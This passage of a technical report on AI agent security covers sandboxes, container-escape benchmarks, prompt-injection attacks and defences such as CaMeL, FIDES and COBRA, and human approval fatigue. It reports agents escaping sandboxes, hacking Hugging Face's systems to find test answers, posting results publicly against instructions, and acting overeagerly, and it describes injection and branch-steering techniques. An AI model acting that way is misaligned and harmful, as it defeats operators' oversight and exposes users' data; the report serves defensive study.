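Claude Code began without a sandbox and relied on approval requests, which users soon stopped reading carefully. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude can read files, write inside the workspace and run commands without asking, but cannot use the network by default. Approval requests fell by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

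Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. This was impractical because whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not even explain the problem to the user. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. It moved locally installed connectors outside too, where they run like any other program on the user's computer, so administrators have to decide which to trust. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software.

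Users can share a folder with Cowork as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without deletion. If the support company kept its tickets as files, the last setting would prevent the loss in case B.

### How well containers hold

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can break out of containers. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 containers, each with a known weakness, and put each one inside a virtual machine so that an escape would do no harm. They told the models to read a file outside the container.

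In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 escaped the sandbox in 49% of runs. The models did well against simple configuration mistakes that a security professional would exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at the middle level of difficulty, and no model succeeded at the two hardest levels. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try often. In later tests of newer models with forty times the token budget, Claude Mythos Preview solved so much of the benchmark that it no longer measures the model's limit.

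The researchers put a weakness in every container they tested, so the rates do not measure how often a well-configured container fails. The results show that an agent with a reason to look for a configuration mistake is now likely to find and exploit one. Marchand and colleagues note that large hosting companies tend to use virtual machines or gVisor, while many open-source agents and developers' own tools rely on ordinary containers.

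### Codex's sandbox and its defaults

On a user's own machine, Codex works much like Claude Code and uses the same operating-system features on macOS and Linux. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex adds to its usual limits on writing and network access by recommending read-only access in folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo.

Codex also keeps some folders inside the workspace read-only, including those that hold its own settings and the project's version history. Programs outside the sandbox read these folders and act on their contents, so an agent that could rewrite them might get another program to do what the sandbox forbids.

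The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. Setup scripts first install the software the project needs, with access to the network and any passwords the user has supplied. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work. An attack hidden in a file the agent reads could not steal those passwords or send data out directly. Malicious software that arrives during setup still has access to the passwords and the network for a short time.

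Web search is a partial exception to the network limit. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant text just before the agent reads it. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

Users can weaken these protections. One setting turns on network access for commands, and another restricts that access to approved addresses. The restriction is off by default, so a user who only turns on network access gives the agent unrestricted access to the internet. Another mode removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. OpenAI (2026) disables that mode for its own staff with settings they cannot override. Its network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

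### The request an employee pasted in

Network limits have to hold even when the user agrees to the action, as Anthropic's phishing exercise shows. An employee pasted in a researcher's prompt, and Anthropic concludes that after that, only the environment could have stopped the passwords from being sent out, either by blocking the connection or by keeping the password file out of reach.

Claude Code's sandbox ordinarily lets Claude read files outside the workspace, so it would probably have left the passwords readable and relied on the network limit. If the user can lift that limit by approving a connection, the employee who has just asked Claude to run the script may well do so. A limit that the user cannot lift, or an environment with no passwords in it, doesn't depend on the employee becoming suspicious.

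After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read messages there. The team then added a unique marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Data that left through an approved address

The second failure happened in Cowork, and someone outside Anthropic reported it. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account on that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

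Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could talk to, and now describes it as a grant of capabilities. Suppose the list contains the addresses a₁ to aₙ, and F(a) stands for everything that anyone can do at address a, with any account. The agent then gains

F(a₁) ∪ F(a₂) ∪ … ∪ F(aₙ),

which is every function at every address on the list. The person who adds an address usually has one function in mind, such as downloading a library. If the same address also lets people upload files, the agent can now upload files, and if anyone can open an account there, an attacker can be waiting to receive them.

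Convenient lists of allowed domains give agents very broad network access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes a ready-made list of about 70 domains for cloud tasks that need software from the internet. The list includes github.com and google.com, which host far more than software libraries. It is optional and saves users much trial and error, but few users are likely to know everything people can do on these sites.

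Administrators can narrow the access they grant. GitHub's firewall accepts entries for a single section of a website. Codex can restrict requests to the types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, although the web address in a read request can still carry data to whoever runs the site. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork by checking the account as well as the address. Software inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

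The support assistant has the same problem with email. A reply to a customer and a message to the attacker go through the same server, so an allowlist that names the company's email provider permits both, which means the limit has to apply to the recipient instead.

### The package mirror at OpenAI

A more serious failure in July 2026 also began with a permitted service. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in sandboxes without direct internet access, with its usual product safeguards switched off. The agents could reach an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of software packages so that nobody has to download them from the internet. OpenAI reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror and used one to reach the internet. It says they then broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers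 to the test.

Well before that, agents had been using the mirror to leave notes for one another. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that were meant only for fetching packages but also let them write files.

OpenAI has since removed the mirror from this environment and moved the work into small virtual machines. It now sets independent network limits at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, so that breaking one set does not disable the other. It also treats every service an agent can reach as a possible indirect route out. The agents in these tests were unusually capable and were assigned to hack, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do this. It is still strong evidence against assuming that an agent without a direct internet connection cannot reach the internet.

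### Where sandboxes break

Anthropic finds that standard components, such as hypervisors and gVisor, have been dependable, and that its failures came from parts it built itself. One failure was in Cowork's network filter. In three other cases, Claude Code read and acted on a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the project, so a stranger's project could run code as soon as someone opened it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first.

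According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an early version of Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect one of the agent's own settings files in some circumstances. The mistake was in how Claude Code had set up the standard tool underneath. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes poor isolation in the part of Codex that runs JavaScript.

An agent can often act outside its sandbox without breaking it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandboxes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it. Project folders contain many files that control other programs, so permission to write in the folder can amount to permission to act outside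 it. In another case, the software allowed a command because its name suggested that it only displayed information, but it could do more with certain options.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for this problem, but Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws the researchers found. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it judged the flaws difficult to exploit.

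The good record of standard components may also be less reassuring than it was, because it comes mostly from years in which the attackers were human. The package mirror at OpenAI was an established product from another company, and agents found several new flaws in it within weeks. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. IT Brief New Zealand describes another OpenAI model that was told to report its results only on Slack. It spent about an hour looking for a gap in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox had been adequate for earlier models because they gave up at that step.

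Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its sandboxing as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that others can inspect it.

### Upkeep and exceptions

Tight limits block useful actions as well as harmful ones. An agent without network access cannot download a missing library, and one with read-only access to tickets cannot close them. Somebody has to keep adjusting the limits as the work changes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that set read, write and deny rules for each folder and an allow or deny rule for each domain. A narrow rule can reopen part of a folder that a broader rule has closed, and one profile can combine settings from the company and the user. These rules allow precise limits, but an administrator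 has to understand how they interact to know what the agent can reach.

Users usually take a quicker route and add an exception. When Claude Code or Codex asks for approval, the user can often choose to allow all similar commands in future. According to Anthropic figures cited by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026. If S is the set of actions the sandbox allows and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets that the user's rules allow, the agent can do anything in

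S ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

without asking. The set grows with every rule and shrinks only when someone deletes one.

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get an agent to request an overly broad permission rule. They used AI models to build software projects in which such a rule looked useful for a routine task, and revised each project to get the agent to ask for it. They tried 25 cases on each of four combinations of agent and model. In 58 of the 100 cases, the agent asked for a rule broad enough to serve the attacker's goal. When the researchers assumed that the user had approved the rule, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 47 of those 58 cases without asking for approval again.

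If every user approved, the attack would succeed in 47% of cases. That figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the researchers did not test how many real users would approve, and they could practise on a copy of the agent under attack. But practice wasn't always necessary. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a plain planted request for the permission worked in 18 of 25 cases, as often as the elaborate projects did.

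In these attacks, the harness applied its rules deterministically, but the agent had helped write those rules after reading the attacker's text. A company can prevent this by having the rules set outside the session. OpenAI advises users to adjust the default boundary when it doesn't fit their work, rather than rely on one-off exceptions. GitHub lets organisation owners stop individual projects from adding addresses to the firewall's allowlist, which projects can do by default. Microsoft recommends that permissions in general expire with the task, and doing the same with these rules would also keep an old approval from helping a new attack.

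### Should hard limits come first?

Anthropic bases its argument for designing containment first on two incidents, the phishing exercise and the upload from Cowork. It chose them to illustrate a lesson, so they cannot show how often containment matters more than the model's behaviour.

Some evidence points the other way. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack systems outside its task in the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's products instead of the sparse ones from the test. Few changes to a sandbox could reduce the rate as much, and this change takes little effort. A developer who could do only one thing to make such an attack less likely might reasonably start with the instructions.

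The order makes more sense as advice about design than as a ranking of how much each layer helps. An agent's access determines how much damage an error can do. A developer who limits access first can decide how much error is tolerable, rather than granting access, steering the model afterwards and hoping the error rate is low enough for whatever the agent can reach. Narrow access also makes the other layers less work to run, as the 84% fall in Claude Code's approval requests shows.

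How much this advice helps depends on the agent's job. A coding agent can do most of its work in one folder with no network access, so hard limits remove most of the possible harm and little of the usefulness. The support assistant has to read strangers' mail, look up customers, pay refunds and send replies. Limits can cap each refund at the price of the order and restrict replies to known addresses. But the assistant may still follow an instruction in an email and send one customer's details to another, and no limit on files, addresses or amounts will prevent that.

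## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

To stop the assistant from sending one customer's details to another, the software around it has to track whose details they are and where the request for them came from. Several research groups have built agents that do this. Their designs aim to ensure that the text of an email, hostile or not, cannot decide what the agent does, whereas a detector tries to recognise hostile emails.

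### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

An engineer can apply source-sink analysis to the whole support assistant. Its sources, the places where untrusted text enters, include the inbox and any part of a customer record that customers fill in themselves, such as a delivery note. Its sinks are the tools that an attacker could misuse to send email, issue refunds and delete tickets. These two sources and three sinks make six paths. For each path, the engineer can remove the source, remove the sink or control what passes between them. A support desk has to read and answer customers' mail, so it mostly needs the third option.

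Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the data out. In case A, the three are the customer records, the stranger's email and the outgoing mail. Removing any one of them would stop the leak.

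External communication is the hardest capability to remove completely, because a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link can also send data out. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that had all three capabilities: it could read comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish changes. Companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the way data gets out, but they can't protect a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's database.

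### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it to other harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

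An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The support assistant has all three, so the company would have to give one up:

| Property given up | What the company does | Effect on case A | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Lets the assistant read mail only from trusted senders | The hostile email never reaches the model | The assistant cannot help most customers |
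| Private data and sensitive systems | Disconnects it from customer records and payments | The assistant has no customer list to send | It can answer only general questions |
| Changes and outside communication | Has staff approve every reply and refund | A person can refuse to send the list | Staff must read every draft |

Meta allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could search the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. Splitting the job between two sessions is still risky, because the session that reads the email can pass hostile instructions in its summary to the session that can open the database.

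The rule is easy to apply, and its main point needs no experimental support, since an agent can't leak data it can't reach. But Meta warns that an agent following the rule can still make mistakes or send spam, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this kind of restriction for higher-risk uses but notes that it may make agents less useful.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the mail

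CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the design builds on his earlier dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, one model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

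The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in the pattern. If the reading model has to find the address for a reply, a hostile email can make it return the attacker's address. The planning model's program then sends the reply there, even though the plan hasn't changed.

CaMeL therefore also checks where each value came from. If an employee asks the support assistant to answer the newest email with the status of the customer's order, it works like this:

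1. The planning model, or planner, receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python before any model has read the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, or reader. The reader returns a value in the format the program asks for, such as an order number.
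4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy for that tool. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the employee.

For this request, the program might be:

```python
email   = read_newest_email()
number  = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email)
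address = ask_reader("Where should the reply go?", email)
order   = look_up_order(number)
reply   = ask_reader("Write a reply with the order's status", order)
send_email(to=address, body=reply)   # BLOCKED: address may not read order
```

The email in case A contains a request for the whole customer list. The request has no effect because no line of the program looks up more than one order and the reader has no tools.

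A more careful attacker would work within the program, sending an email that quotes another customer's order number and asks for a reply to an outside address. The reader might return both values, and the interpreter would then look up the order. But only the staff and the customer who placed the order may read it, and the reply inherits that restriction. The policy for sending email requires the recipient to be allowed to read the contents, so the interpreter blocks the reply. This prevents the leak from one customer to another that hard limits could not stop. The policy would also block a reply to an honest customer who wrote from a new address.

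Willison prefers this approach to adding another detector because even if a detector catches 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the ones it misses. CaMeL's check is deterministic, but someone has to write the policies and keep them current, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

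### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. To test security, they combine the tasks with planted instructions that serve an attacker's goal.

The 2025 CaMeL paper states that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's evaluation, and neither shows an email taking over the plan. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document, which CaMeL is not meant to protect against. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

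Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction as comparatively modest in the published evaluations. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a much larger one. In its rerun of an adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A rival's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, but *The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a collapse in usefulness when policy checks are on.

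In the same reruns, which used the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when its policy checks were off. Separating the planner from the reader was therefore not enough in these tests. Much of the protection came from the policies, which also blocked useful work.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one action, sees the result and chooses again. If a result contains untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

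FIDES labels every value as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then a text made from x and y has the readers

R(x) ∩ R(y).

For example, a customer and the staff may read a complaint, but only the staff may read an internal memo. A reply based on both documents can go only to the staff, even if it repeats nothing confidential from the memo. Trust works similarly, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Once the planner has read untrusted text, the policy blocks consequential actions such as a bank transfer.

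A planner that sees no untrusted text cannot respond to it, so FIDES can show the planner a very limited answer based on that text. To handle "set up a meeting if one of my emails asks for one", the planner has a reader model without tools answer yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The planner could also let the reader model choose from a fixed list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email.

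Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without these restricted answers on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. After they removed attacks that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks. The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks whose plan depends on data the agent reads |
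|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered part of that loss, completing 50% of tasks. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were GPT-4o's own errors, such as confusing one variable with another, so current models should lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the loss from a CaMeL-based design tended to shrink as models improved.

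The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear, and an attacker can exploit a source that the company wrongly marks as trusted.

### Agents that click on a screen

A developer can write a policy for a tool that sends email because every call to it sends an email. An agent that operates a computer through the screen might only have a tool that clicks at a position, and the same click could open a preview or confirm a payment.

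*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents but leaves out its data policies. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each branch, a second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo.

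The protected version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of a set of 109 computer tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires someone who can tell which of the five attempts worked.

Fixing the plan in advance stops an attacker from adding an action, but the attacker can still influence which planned action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step to close such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the page's code and double-checking with other models, but versions of their attacks got past both.

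*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger remedy called COBRA. Before the agent sees any web page, a model attaches limits to each branch of the plan, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may send. Ordinary software then checks the web request that each click produces against these limits, because the request has a clearer meaning than the click.

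On 74 attacks from the researchers' own benchmark, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL adaptation. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. In a broader test of 361 computer tasks with five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% as an ordinary agent and 39% in COBRA.

COBRA also reduces a problem with sandboxes, which is that an attack can still misuse an approved address. In one outside benchmark, 14 attacks used an unauthorised function on a site the agent was allowed to visit. All 14 succeeded when COBRA only checked the site's address, and none did when it had an approved list of the site's functions, but few sites publish such lists. A model also writes the limits that COBRA's software enforces, so the limits themselves can be wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 sets of limits and found one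 that was too strict and one that allowed an unauthorised operation.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL can lose track of untrusted text when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL planner and no data policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

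The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planner read the planted text and added an email to the attacker.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, so the gap between agents was real but rarely exploited. A company that splits its support assistant into a mail reader and a refund agent would have the same gap unless it passes the tags from one agent to the other.

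### OpenAI's Safe Url

Widely used products have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, protects one kind of sink, the URLs that ChatGPT loads. If a hostile page gets the agent to load an image from a URL that ends with the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the logs of the site that hosts the image.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the addresses an agent loads. A crawler with no access to users' conversations keeps an index of addresses it has found on the public web. The agent can automatically load any address in the index. If the exact address is missing, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address the crawler found independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from that conversation.

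OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might learn to ignore them.

If the hostile email in case A contained instructions to load a link with customers' names in it, this check would catch it. The check would not inspect the body of an outgoing email, so the company would need another check for that. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of information can still leak.

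### Chrome's agent

Google's browser agent borrows from CaMeL but lets its planner read web pages. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) acknowledges that this leaves the planner open to prompt injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so a hostile page cannot inject instructions into it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner must propose another. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

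Like Claude Code's action classifier, the critic is protected by receiving less input, but it remains a probabilistic control. An attack can succeed if the resulting action looks like a reasonable step in the user's task.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. In the full design, the agent may only read some sites, but may both read and act on others. A separate check, also shielded from page content, decides whether a new site is relevant. The browser can withhold content from all other sites from the model, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is reading. Parker notes that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, much as Safe Url does.

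If the support assistant worked through Chrome and the hostile email told it to paste the customer list into an unfamiliar site, the site limits should stop it. If the email told it to reply with the list instead, the site limits would not help, because the assistant needs the company's mail site for its job. The critic would then have to detect that sending the list is unrelated to the employee's request.

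*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still listed the critic and the site limits among Chrome's main defences in August 2026. Google's two accounts explain the design but give no attack success rates, so they don't show how often attacks get past the critic.

### Harm without a hostile instruction

These designs trust the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the attacker's script, so CaMeL's planner would have received it as a legitimate request and could have turned it into a program. A policy against sending passwords off the machine could still block the last step, but keeping untrusted text away from the planner would not help.

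These defenses also don't stop overeager actions. In case B, the planner could write a program that deletes every ticket nobody has changed for a year. The request comes from an employee and the dates come from the company's own database, so every value is trusted. Costa and colleagues saw a milder example in AgentDojo, where a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because it was large and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This broke no policy because the agent had not looked at any untrusted text.

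False information can lead to a wrong action that the policy permits. When a customer lies about a missing refund, the email contains no instruction to the model, and the money would go to the right customer. A planted hotel review can make a bad hotel sound good, and a hostile email can make a reader return an empty summary. COBRA has a similar problem when a price appears only on the screen, because an advertisement can display an identical-looking false price.

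The most awkward tasks are those in which the user wants the text to determine the action. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns in which CaMeL's planner wrote a loop to carry out whichever tool call the file specified. The loop did what the user wanted, but with policy checks off it let an attacker choose the actions. With checks on, FIDES blocks most such banking tasks, as its designers intended. Wang and colleagues found that, on tasks of this kind, defences that control an agent's actions often cost up to three times as much to run or made the agent give up early.

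The support assistant's original instruction, "Deal with new mail", is such a task. The company could make it safer by listing in advance the actions an email may lead to, such as an order update, a refund for a double charge or a new ticket. The reader would choose one item from the list, and each item would have its own limits. A hostile email could still cause the reader to choose the refund, but the payment system would find no double charge and reject it. Staff would have to handle any message that fits none of the items.

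## Human approval

Several of these designs have a person decide when software cannot. CaMeL's interpreter can prompt the employee for approval before a tool call, and Meta allows an agent to have all three risky properties if somebody supervises it. This only helps if the person notices when something is wrong, and studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't.

### Forms of approval

Approval takes four main forms. With a prompt per action, the harness waits for the user to allow or deny each tool call. In a plan review, the agent lists its intended steps and the user accepts or rejects the list before anything runs. Some products let the agent work freely but require confirmation of selected high-stakes actions, such as payments. Under live supervision, the agent doesn't wait for permission, but the user watches and can interrupt or take over.

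The table shows how each would work when an employee tells the support assistant to "clear out the old tickets".

| Form | What the employee sees in case B | How the deletion could still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt per action | One request for the search and another for the deletion, among dozens of others that day | The employee clicks "allow" out of habit |
| Plan review | "Find tickets with no changes for a year, then delete them" | The plan sounds right, and nobody knows yet which tickets it covers |
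| Confirmation of selected actions | One request, just before the deletion | The assistant fails to ask |
| Live supervision | The search results and the deletion as they happen | The deletion finishes before the employee can stop it |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how developers oversee coding agents. It also counts the limits they set beforehand and the checks they make afterwards as oversight.

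Live supervision seems to suit experienced users. Anthropic found that they automatically approve Claude Code's actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt it more often. Live supervision depends on users noticing that the agent has gone off track, which becomes harder as models write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Showing more of the agent's work may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Some harm also happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took about nine seconds.

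### Operator's confirmations

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an early consumer agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and clicking. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes testing the model without safeguards on 100 tasks that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases of removing labels from many emails at once.

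OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask the user before finalising an action with outside effects. The instruction, which Rehberger extracted and Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, told the model to ask before the last step of a task, such as submitting a purchase, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart.

On 607 test tasks that called for a confirmation, the model asked 92% of the time on average. OpenAI also states that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that the second may assume that users catch every mistake they are asked about. If r is the share of mistakes for which the model asks and d is the share of those that the user then notices, confirmations prevent

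r × d

of the mistakes. With r = 0.92, they prevent 92% if users notice everything, but only 46% if users notice half. The system card gives no measurement of d.

Operator had other controls for riskier situations. It refused some tasks, including bank transactions, and in a synthetic test it refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the user took over the browser to enter passwords or payment details, and the agent took no screenshots during that time. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

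ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new model requested confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was at least 99.9% for the most critical actions, such as completing a payment or changing who can open a document.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well, and its *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the product asks by default before it visits a new website, though users can let ChatGPT vet the addresses or allow every site. It is also designed to ask before an action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial or legal commitment, even on a site the user has allowed. The agent can keep working after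 the user closes the computer, so these confirmations must partly replace watch mode.

Payments have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 2026) announced a way for agents to pay that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The scan confirms who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the total. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

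### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. In its post on containment, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and in a later post, from August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

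A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The gap between approval rates for prompts and plans suggests carelessness more strongly, because it shows that users of the same product do reject some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is unsafe.

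Users' efforts to avoid approval requests are clearer evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 105 of them to user review. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

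*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, concludes that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust it more. A company should therefore be wary of giving an agent wider permissions just because users always approve its actions.

### The study of 1,053 testers

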